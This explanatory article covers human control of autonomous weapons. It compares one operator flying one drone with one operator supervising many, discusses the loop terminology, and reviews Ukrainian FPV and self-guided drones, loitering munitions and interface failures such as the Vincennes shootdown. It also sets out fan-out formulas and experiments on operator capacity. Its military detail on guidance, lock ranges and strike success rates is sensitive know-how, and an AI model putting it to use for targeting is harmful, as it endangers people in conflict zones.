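# Human control of autonomous weapons when one operator has one machine or many

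## The two arrangements and the terms used for them

Human control of autonomous weapons refers to how people direct, supervise and stop weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Governments have discussed it at the United Nations since 2014. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observed in *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that for most of that time governments had pictured one operator with one weapon or a few. Armed forces now want one operator to run many machines at once. That changes what the operator can do after launch, in particular whether he or she can change the mission's objective or abort it.

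A pilot flying a single attack drone watches its camera feed, steers by hand, chooses a vehicle and flies the drone into it. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, the pilot steers away.

A supervisor with a dozen drones marks an area on a map and specifies a kind of target to look for. The drones divide the searching and striking among themselves, and if one crashes, another takes over its part. The supervisor sees twelve symbols on the map and perhaps one video feed. To spare the ambulance, the supervisor has to notice it, work out which drone is heading for it, and send an order that either reaches that drone in time or changes the task of the whole group.

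The pilot works in a *narrow loop*, in which one operator controls one machine and can act on it directly. The supervisor works in a *wider loop*, in which one operator supervises many machines and acts mostly on the group.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage (attack) targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Defense Department's definition, which Watts quotes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, is almost the same. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence, and many military drones are not autonomous weapons.

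The pilot's drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human makes every choice about the target. Whether the dozen drones are autonomous depends on how targets are selected. If the supervisor points to each target and the drones only determine which of them flies to it, a person has selected the targets. If the drones attack whatever fits a description, they are an autonomous weapon, even if the supervisor is watching.

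Diplomats have argued over single words of the definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. The group's 2025 draft described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described the possible addition of "identify" as one of the most debated issues of that week's session. The word is back in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Adding it could narrow the definition: if a weapon has to do all three things, one whose targets a person has already identified might not be covered. The chair also changed "user" to "operator", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

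The chair closed part of that gap in September 2026 by explaining that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within the class to attack, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a supervisor who orders a group of drones to attack any artillery in a valley has not selected the targets. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript.

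### Three questions that get confused

"The loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor measures something, a controller works out a response, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early drawing by the engineer Sheridan and colleagues in which such a circuit includes a human, who is then literally in the loop. Legal writers use the term more loosely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2023 law article in which "the loop" means any decision process that involves an algorithm.

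For weapons, three labels are common, and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines them in much the usual way:

- *In the loop*: a human must approve each engagement.
- *On the loop*: a human watches and can stop the machine.
- *Out of the loop*: no human can step in after activation.

The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) explains the terms using buttons. The Patriot air-defence system fires only if someone presses "Confirm", while the Phalanx gun fires unless someone presses "Abort". A sea mine has neither button. The article adds that having a veto does not guarantee it will be used, since the person holding it may be distracted, dead or overwhelmed with data.

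These labels cover only one of three questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is how many machines the person has. The second is whether that person must approve a strike or can only veto it. The third is whether the human decision comes when someone writes the targeting rules, when someone plans the mission, or seconds before impact.

The number of machines does not determine the other two. A supervisor with ten drones who must confirm every strike is in the loop for each one, while a fighter pilot who fires a single missile may have no control over it after launch. A British training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, as an example. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the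 aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the launch, but not if it refers to the final approach.

The human role can also change while the number of machines stays the same. Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, makes software that can move several drones into an area without a pilot for each. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, says in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) that either human pilots then attack the targets by hand, or operators pick the targets and the drones carry out the attacks.

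A human decision can come long before the strike. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* separates a "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, from a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Sari (2026) argues that military staffs have always selected targets in steps, starting with a pool of candidates and narrowing it, so people have done some of the selecting even where an autonomous weapon does the rest.

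This is why people can mean very different things by "human control". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, writes that for some it requires a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer who codes part of the targeting exercises some of it years earlier. Engineers' choices do shape what a weapon attacks, but engineers cannot see what is there at the time of the attack, such as an ambulance. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, argues more generally that as autonomy rises, human judgment moves into design and policy, and deliberation at the moment of action is lost.

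In principle, then, any answer to one of the questions can go with any answer to the others, but in practice the number of machines affects the other answers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, requiring human approval assumes a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. Every added machine uses up some of that attention. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli go further and call direct control of the individual robots in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive, so that human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. That seems right for steering, since nobody can fly fifty drones by hand, but less obviously right for strikes, because one person might manage to approve fifty attacks if they came far enough apart.

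The British card also has the label "over the loop" for someone who oversees the strategy without fine control. That person may be less able to step in than a person on the loop, or may know too little to judge when to do so. A supervisor in the wider loop who has only a nominal veto could easily end up in this position. *Humanwashing* argues that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop explains little about who controls what.

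### Where "narrow" and "wider" come from

"Narrow loop" and "wider loop" are not standard terms for one operator controlling one machine or many, and the idea is older than any such name. *One Man, Many Robots* (2003), published by Military.com, describes a test in the California desert in which a lone pilot operated three robotic planes at once in basic manoeuvres. At the time, every Predator drone in the air had its own person on the ground. The article presents the test as the first of its kind and describes it in terms of one person and a team of drones, without mentioning loops.

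"Wider loop" and "narrow" were both in print by 2018, but they described the stage of the decision rather than the number of machines. In 2017, The Strategist used "wider loop" for the Dutch government's position that humans can exercise control through the targeting process as a whole, a position Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticised as too permissive. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof remarked that the debate keeps a narrow focus on the weapon and its operator during use. There is no known early use of the pair for the number of machines, and the numerical sense looks like a recent, informal borrowing.

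The same case can fit one of the two senses but not the other. A commander who sets the target criteria for one missile and then launches it has acted in the wider loop in the Dutch sense, even with only one machine to think about.

Military writers have plainer names for the numerical contrast. *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), Richard Drake's guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the terms "one-to-one" and "one-to-many" control. In Drake's account of one-to-many control, the operator sets objectives and constraints, such as searching an area or investigating a radar track, while software handles navigation and keeps the aircraft apart. The operator's remaining tasks are to authorise engagements and to retask the group when the threat or the mission changes.

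### Salvo, separate pilots, many platforms, swarm

A dozen drones in the air can be any of four things, and the operator's role differs in each, but news reports call almost any large group of drones a swarm.

In a *salvo*, a crew launches several weapons together or in quick succession and coordinates them mostly through a plan made before launch. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist in 2026, gives the example of Britain's Brimstone missile. The first one fired goes for the highest-priority target, the next for the second-highest, and so on. The weapons can be redirected after launch only if they have a link back to the crew. The number of drones doesn't show how they are coordinated, since even the large groups in drone light shows can follow a script from start to finish.

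*Several separately piloted drones* are several narrow loops, each with one pilot and one drone. For example, ten pilots might attack one position with ten drones, coordinating with one another. Each pilot can still break off their own attack. Drake objects that every extra drone adds another video feed and another set of decisions, and that the mission breaks up into individual sorties.

With *one operator and many platforms*, software does most of the flying. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a version that a Ukrainian assault battalion uses to deliver cargo. The operator specifies an area on a map, the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding, and they fly there without GPS. All the drones appear in one interface, where the operator switches between them with a click. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes,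 one drone at a time, and so returns to a narrow loop for the part of the flight that needs the most care.

A *swarm* is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves towards a shared task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli stress that a large number of systems is not a swarm unless they coordinate with each other. A useful test is whether the remaining drones share out a lost drone's work without being told. In the Ukrainian cargo flights, as the ministry describes them, the operator and the system that computes the routes do the planning.

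Most existing systems fall short of that test. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), Robert Tollast calls current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. Tollast writes that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to an extent, but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Tollast calls even Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 attack in which Ukraine sent 117 partially autonomous drones against Russian bombers, only "swarm-like".

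Others make stronger claims. The Straits Times article reports that several Ukrainian suppliers already deploy swarming systems on a small scale, and Fink says his company began using swarm technology in combat in April 2024. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "swarm" means. In one of Swarmer's reported successes, a single operator controlled a scout and two bombers, which could be called a very small swarm or one person with three aircraft. Tollast's stricter usage is more helpful for judging control because it depends on whether the machines respond to new situations as a group. If they do, an operator cannot predict each drone's actions from the orders alone.

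### Why armed forces want the wider loop

The main motive for giving one operator many drones is that pilots are scarcer than drones. One-to-one control limits the number of drones in the air to the number of people who can fly them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for a military baseline of at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft. US civil rules similarly bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

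Most uncrewed systems need crews of several people rather than a single operator, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*. The Straits Times article says that even the smallest drone can need up to six people for control and maintenance, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Drake's RUSI commentary gives a figure of 150 to 200 people for older, larger types.

Training adds to the problem. Drake estimates that it takes three to four weeks to train one operator of a traditional remotely piloted weapon, which is manageable until an army wants thousands. Operators also have to keep learning, because new software, sensors and radios arrive every six to twelve weeks. In Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*, a former Pentagon official says the US Army and Marine Corps each train "dozens" of drone operators a year but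 need thousands. Ukraine, which has far more experience, trained 5,000 in a year, according to Tollast's RUSI count.

Ukraine also faces a larger enemy, and Blue News reports the hope that a few operators with dozens or even hundreds of attack drones could offset Russia's numbers. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns a whole bombing raid to one operator, and attributes this to a shortage of people. The battalion that adopted multi-drone control for cargo doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Drake adds that having fewer operators near the front leaves the enemy fewer people and radio signals to find.

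The saving in staff is smaller than one would expect from the ratio of machines to operators. Tollast notes that drivers, engineers, and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly support each operator. One pilot with five bombers does the work of five pilots, but people still have to arm, launch and repair five aircraft.

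## How one operator controls one weapon

Armed forces treat an attack as a sequence of steps, often called a kill chain. People find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it and authorise the attack. A person or machine guides the weapon until it strikes, and then people assess the result. Weapons took over parts of this sequence long ago. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, starts its history with a 1943 torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines.

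One operator with one weapon may control all of these steps or hardly any, depending on the weapon's design. The table compares a drone that a pilot flies all the way, a drone that steers itself over the last stretch, and a loitering weapon, which flies around an area until it detects something to attack.

| Design | Who picks the object to hit | What the operator sees near the end | Last chance to stop |
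|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator | Live video, while the link works | A few seconds before impact |
| Drone that steers itself over the last stretch | The operator, who marks it on a screen | Live video, while the link works | A few seconds before impact if the link works and the software allows it, otherwise the handover to the software |
| Loitering weapon that picks its own target | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Launch, unless the weapon has a link to the operator |

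### Flying the whole attack by hand

Ukraine's small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera, are a common example of the first design. The attack drone often isn't the one that finds the target. Before one attack on the occupied village of Borysivka, a surveillance drone spotted signs that an enemy drone team had moved into some warehouses (Chivers 2025, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*). At this point the pilot has only a report or someone else's footage, and can still change any part of the plan, including whether to launch.

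The pilot identifies the target by flying the drone to it and looking through the camera. At Borysivka, a navigator sat beside the pilot and checked the camera image against a digital map before they agreed on a building. They could tell that it was the right building, but not necessarily who was inside. The picture may be poor, because many FPV drones still send analogue video, which CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes as cheap and reliable but low in resolution. People also make mistakes with better equipment. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to mistaken identification, mostly by human operators.

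The person at the controls may not be the person who decides on the attack. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes fighter pilots whose targets were selected before the mission. They check that their weapons have the right coordinates and seem to be working, then drop their bombs. An Italian air force general told Saxon that responsibility for choosing a lawful target rests with the chain of command and the officer who approved the mission. The pilot can refuse to release the bomb but may not see anything that would be a reason to refuse.

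An FPV pilot has more information, because the camera keeps sending pictures after launch. At common distances the drone often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its final approach, according to Chivers. The information used to authorise the attack may be out of date by then, but the pilot can look again, wait, choose another target or turn away during the flight.

On the final approach, the pilot has little time to change the drone's course. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. At 110 km/h, the upper end of the speeds Chivers gives for small multicopters, a drone covers about 60 to 90 metres in that time. A pilot who notices a child beside the target when the drone is 50 metres away has probably noticed too late. The pilot also needs a moment to understand the picture and react, which adds to the distance needed to avoid the child.

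The strike destroys the drone's camera, so assessing the result usually takes a second drone. At Borysivka another drone filmed the explosion against an outer wall, but it remained unclear whether the attack had hurt anyone. An assessment can prevent a second strike on an empty building or on people who have come to help the wounded.

### Handing over the last stretch

Many Ukrainian drones can now complete the final approach by themselves, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator quoted in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. A person still picks the target. CSIS describes the process for the VGI-9, a widely used targeting system. The pilot flies to the area, searches the live video using an enlarged view, confirms the target and locks onto it. The software then steers the drone to the selected point. The pilot can make small corrections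 to the flight path while the link to the drone works.

Some products leave the pilot more control than that. Chivers watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, in which a pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car and took both hands off the controller. The drone dived at the car by itself. Just before impact, the pilot took back control and turned the drone away, then repeated the exercise from higher up.

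The drone at Borysivka also had self-guidance. It lost its link on the way down and continued to the building, so neither the pilot nor the navigator could have called it off. Enemy jamming often causes such losses, but the drone's own movements during an attack can too. Zhluktenko says steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes cut the satellite connection of the Hornet, another strike drone. An operator who switches on the lock therefore has to assume that they may not be able to stop the attack later.

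The distance a drone flies after the lock has also grown. Early NORDA modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. At 110 km/h, this increases the flight time after the lock from about 13 seconds to more than a minute, which is easily long enough for an ambulance to drive into view. The software follows the object that the pilot marked, but the lock itself does not check whether the reasons for attacking it still hold. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explains that such software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

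In return, the operator is more likely to hit the chosen target. CSIS, which drew on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without self-guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. But Ukrainian military technicians told Chivers that weapons with AI tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. These may be different comparisons. A good pilot with a clear signal may well be more accurate than the software, but jamming and radio shadows often disrupt the signal, and CSIS found that even highly skilled operators typically succeed only 30 to 50 percent of the time. Self-guidance makes the drone more likely to carry out the operator's decision, but the operator is then less certain to be able to reverse it.

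The technology has spread fast. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, but drones under full human control were still far more common.

### Letting the weapon pick its target

CNAS classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if people choose its target, or a specific group of targets, before they activate it, and as autonomous if they activate it before anyone has found the object it will hit.

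Israel's Harpy is a loitering weapon that searches for enemy radars and attacks them. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is to launch it. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, and that its current systems did not have the loitering mode. Its promotional material, however, described a weapon that loiters for many hours, "detecting and attacking emitting targets". If the promotional description is right, the operator doesn't see the particular radar before the attack. A radar signal is fairly distinctive, but it doesn't show whether people have moved close to the radar since the launch.

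After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a similar weapon to hunt mobile missile launchers, but decided against fielding it. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A data link would have let an operator give the weapon guidance, but it would have raised the cost and been vulnerable to enemy attack.

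A drone attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can happen without a link. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and let it choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). After launch, no operator could see who was at the gas station or call the drone off.

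An earlier case may have occurred on the Ukrainian side. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a single test two years before, in which ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. Most drones in Ukraine still attack targets that people have picked, and Zhluktenko says all the systems now deployed there keep significant human involvement.

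### What an operator needs to understand and override a weapon

Where a link exists, control depends on what the operator can learn and do through it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), another study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the screens, menus and switches that connect people to these weapons. Operators need to be able to observe the weapon's status, understand how it will behave and influence what it does, which Puscas calls observability, predictability and directability.

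In NORDA's test, the pilot could observe and influence the software, but its behavior is harder to predict. When the pilot switched on the lock, the word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner and cross-hairs settled on the car, so the pilot could see what the software was doing. The pilot could also take back control. But the car drove alone, in daylight, with nothing in the way, and a pilot who has seen only such runs can't know whether the lock will hold in traffic or among parked cars.

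CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That may be enough time to learn how to switch on a target lock. But Puscas argues that operators also need to know where a system is weakest and how its behaviour changes between environments, which seems a lot to learn in a day.

The operator also has to understand what is happening around the weapon. Researchers call this situation awareness and divide it into three levels: perceiving things, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might perceive a white van, understand that it is an ambulance, and project that it will be beside the target when the drone arrives. A sharper image helps with perception but doesn't guarantee understanding or projection.

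An operator with full authority to hold fire can still fire by mistake if the display is misleading. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas writes that a badly designed display gave the crew the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and that the crew trusted the system too much to question its identification. CNAS blames mental overload, as commanders were facing aircraft and gunboats at the same time, and suggests that more automation might have helped. The explanations are compatible, since a confusing display does the most harm when people have no time to study it. But they lead to different remedies, since more automation would not help a crew that already trusted the machine too readily.

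In 2003 American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot can wait for confirmation before it engages, or it can work in an automatic mode and engage unless someone intervenes. The displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training in working that way. Puscas cites a US Army psychologist's conclusion that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

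Long quiet periods also cause trouble, because people can't stay alert indefinitely while a machine does the work. The more reliable the machine, the less ready they tend to be when it fails. Puscas reports that the British defence ministry suggested interfaces should give operators something to search for, such as defined objects or anomalies.

Operators can still leave some of the steering to software. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators preferred to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look while the software flew the aircraft. Designers responded by removing direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, which let operators pay more attention to what was on the ground.

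US policy requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that report the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas warns against reading this as a demand for simple screens, which may hide complexity that the operator needs to know about. The display should also show which mode the weapon is in, when it is nearing the limits of what it can handle, and how to return to manual control. For a drone that can lock onto a target, the quality of the link also matters because it affects whether an order to stop will get through. The VGI-9 shows the pilot the signal strength and the level of interference.

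### The people behind one operator

"One operator" usually means one person at the controls, with others helping. The Borysivka attack needed a pilot and a navigator, and relied on other drones to find the target and film the result.

These people do not have to be in the same place. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes soldiers in southern Ukraine who assemble and launch a heavy attack drone called the Zozulia. Its operator can sit in a control room anywhere in the country, connected by satellite internet.

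In a larger crew, more people can help with a single decision. A navigator can check a map while the pilot flies, and someone watching another drone's video may notice an ambulance before the pilot does. The warning still has to reach the person who can turn the weapon away, which uses up some of the few seconds or minutes available.

### The operator's powers over a single weapon

The fullest control comes with a piloted drone, a working link, a usable picture and a crew that knows the system. A weapon that picks its own target and has no link leaves the operator with no way to influence the attack after launch. Under the best conditions, one operator with one drone can:

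- look at the target again during the flight, from closer up or from another angle
- delay the attack while someone checks what is there
- switch to another target or give the drone a different task
- adjust the aim as the target moves
- take back control from self-guidance, if the software allows it
- abandon the attack until a few seconds before impact
- check the result, usually through a second drone, before ordering another strike

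## Calculating how many machines one operator can supervise

Turning a drone away from an ambulance takes time and attention, and an operator with several drones has to divide both among them. Researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. They have tried to calculate it because testing every combination of machine, task and team size would be slow and expensive, as Crandall and Cummings argued in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007).

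### The basic formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich started from what happens to a robot when its operator looks away. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. It makes good progress soon after an instruction, but the longer the operator ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped or strayed. It needs help once its performance falls below a minimum that the researchers have chosen, and the time until that point is the *neglect time* (NT). The *interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator then takes to understand the problem, decide what to do and give a new instruction.

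Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that. Its share of the operator's time is therefore IT/(NT + IT). If the share is a tenth, the operator can look after ten robots, so the fan-out (FO) is the same fraction turned upside down:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 600 seconds before it needs help (its neglect time), and helping it takes 60 seconds. While it flies alone, the operator can help ten others, so one operator can supervise 11 drones (the fan-out). A drone that a pilot steers by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is 1.

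Fan-out rises if machines can go longer without help or if operators can help them faster, but the two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for longer only because its operator spent a long time writing detailed instructions, which may leave the operator worse off. Designers can also lengthen the neglect time by slowing a robot down, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, such as a tree, but it may get less done. Operators may also step in before a robot needs help if they don't trust it.

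Eleven drones is the upper limit. An operator could supervise that many only by working without a pause, and if each drone needed help just as the operator finished with another.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT). During this time a machine is already performing below the acceptable level, but the operator has not yet started to help it:

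FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Sometimes a machine waits in a queue. If two drones need new routes at once, the second has to wait until the operator has dealt with the first, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. At other times a drone waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to a loss of situation awareness. Too much work can cause that loss, because the operator has to divide attention among the drones, and so can boredom when there is too little to do.

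If each drone in the example waits 120 seconds on average, the calculation becomes 600/(60 + 120) + 1, or 4.3. The limit falls from 11 drones to about 4, even though the operator still takes 60 seconds to help each drone.

This correction is rough because it treats two minutes of waiting as two minutes of the operator's time. While one drone waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that work. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction, but counting the same time twice could make it too low even as a limit.

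### The experiment with four strike drones

In the experiment behind the waiting-time formula, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones each, on a mission to destroy targets in an enemy's air defences. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones on real missions.

The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The operators steered them around new threats, kept them on schedule and answered questions from a simulated commander. After about two hours of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

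- a table of the schedule, with the operator arming and firing the weapons by hand
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline with warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- a timeline with drones that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds. Typically, when a problem went unnoticed, a drone circled because the operator had forgotten to fire, or it flew into a dangerous area and nobody redirected it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

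When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The same reduction would lower the operator's capacity in the example from 11 drones to between 4 and 7.

More help from the software did not always improve results. People who received suggestions spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and following a suggestion sometimes solved one conflict but created another. The drop was smallest with automatic firing, at 36 percent. Operators no longer had to carry out each attack, but they still had to notice when a route or plan needed changing. They also remained responsible for judging whether each attack was appropriate (see the later section on vetoes).

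The sample was very small, and the 36 percent figure rests on three people. The unnoticed waits also varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell could not observe awareness directly, so they counted time as unnoticed if a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, though some of those operators may have been thinking. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so 264 seconds is not a forecast for an actual mission. The finding that operators lost more time to unnoticed problems than to queues is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact figures.

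### Why 70 percent busy is already too busy

The basic formula gives the number of machines that would keep an operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including 1970s work on air traffic controllers, in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the example, each drone takes up a little over 9 percent of the operator's time, so the 70 percent threshold allows seven drones instead of 11.

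Part of the explanation is that queues grow quickly well before the operator runs out of time. In a simple queueing model with one operator and problems that arise at random, the average wait before the operator starts on a problem is

IT × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of time the operator is busy. With an interaction time of 60 seconds, the average wait is 60 seconds if the operator is busy half the time, 140 seconds at 70 percent and 540 seconds at 90 percent. A busy operator has few gaps in which to clear a backlog, so one problem that takes a long time delays many others.

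*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* applies this model to a remote pilot who manages several air taxis and has to speak to air traffic controllers for each one. Saephan and Sadler, both NASA researchers, took the lengths of 1,075 radio calls from an earlier experiment with 12 licensed pilots, then simulated 1,000 half-hour shifts for each fleet size.

| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time busy with calls | Average wait before a call |
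|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 11 | 74% | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

With three times as many aircraft, the average wait is almost ten times as long. In one simulated shift with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break. A real pilot would probably reach 70 percent with fewer than 11 aircraft, because the model leaves out all other work and the time spent switching between aircraft.

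Saephan and Sadler are unsure whether the 70 percent threshold applies to this kind of work, and suggest that the best range may vary by job. They also cite evidence that people perform worse when they are busy less than 40 percent of the time. By that standard, a pilot with four air taxis who only has to make calls has too little work.

An operator's average workload can also hide the busiest moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that one person could help ten robots while being busy only 9 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages do not limit how many robots might need help at once. This matters more in war than in a laboratory because a single jammer can cut the links to several drones simultaneously. Calculations that treat problems as random and unrelated would then underestimate how many drones are waiting for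 the operator.

### What later experiments changed

Crandall and Cummings compared four methods of predicting fan-out with what people achieved. Twelve participants sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but with six or eight they also lost more robots. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

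None of the methods predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger teams, because neglect time depends partly on what the operator chooses to do. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, while people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. The formula with waiting time gave steadier answers, but they were too low, possibly in part because it counted queues twice. People with more robots were also worse at choosing which one to help next.

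*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the human part of neglect time by measuring separately how long a robot can work by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability determines the maximum fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that maximum as the operator's estimate gets less accurate. For example, if an operator checks every drone after 300 seconds when it could have continued for 600, the fan-out in the basic formula drops from 11 to 6. An operator who expects the same drone to last 900 seconds leaves it without help for the last 300.

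In the experiment by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed in a different simulation that the new model was more accurate. If the result holds for drones, armed forces could raise fan-out without changing the drones, by teaching operators how long a drone can function unattended.

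Other researchers have questioned whether there is a single fixed limit. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the usual calculation ignores false alarms, which take the operator's time without helping any machine. *Dynamic Operator Overload* adapts fan-out to predict in real time when an operator is about to fail.

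### FleetScape: 5, 10 and 15 drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the formula to design an experiment on how many drones a pilot could supervise with their mixed-reality display, which shows the drones flying around a miniature city. In early trials, each drone needed help about every 263 seconds, and helping it took 25 seconds on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6, so they tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

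Six experienced drone pilots supervised each fleet for seven minutes during a simulated building inspection. The drones worked mostly by themselves, but the pilots had to relaunch them after charging, take over if a drone lost its GPS signal and change routes to cover more of the buildings. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

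| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (1 = perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (1 = perfect) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
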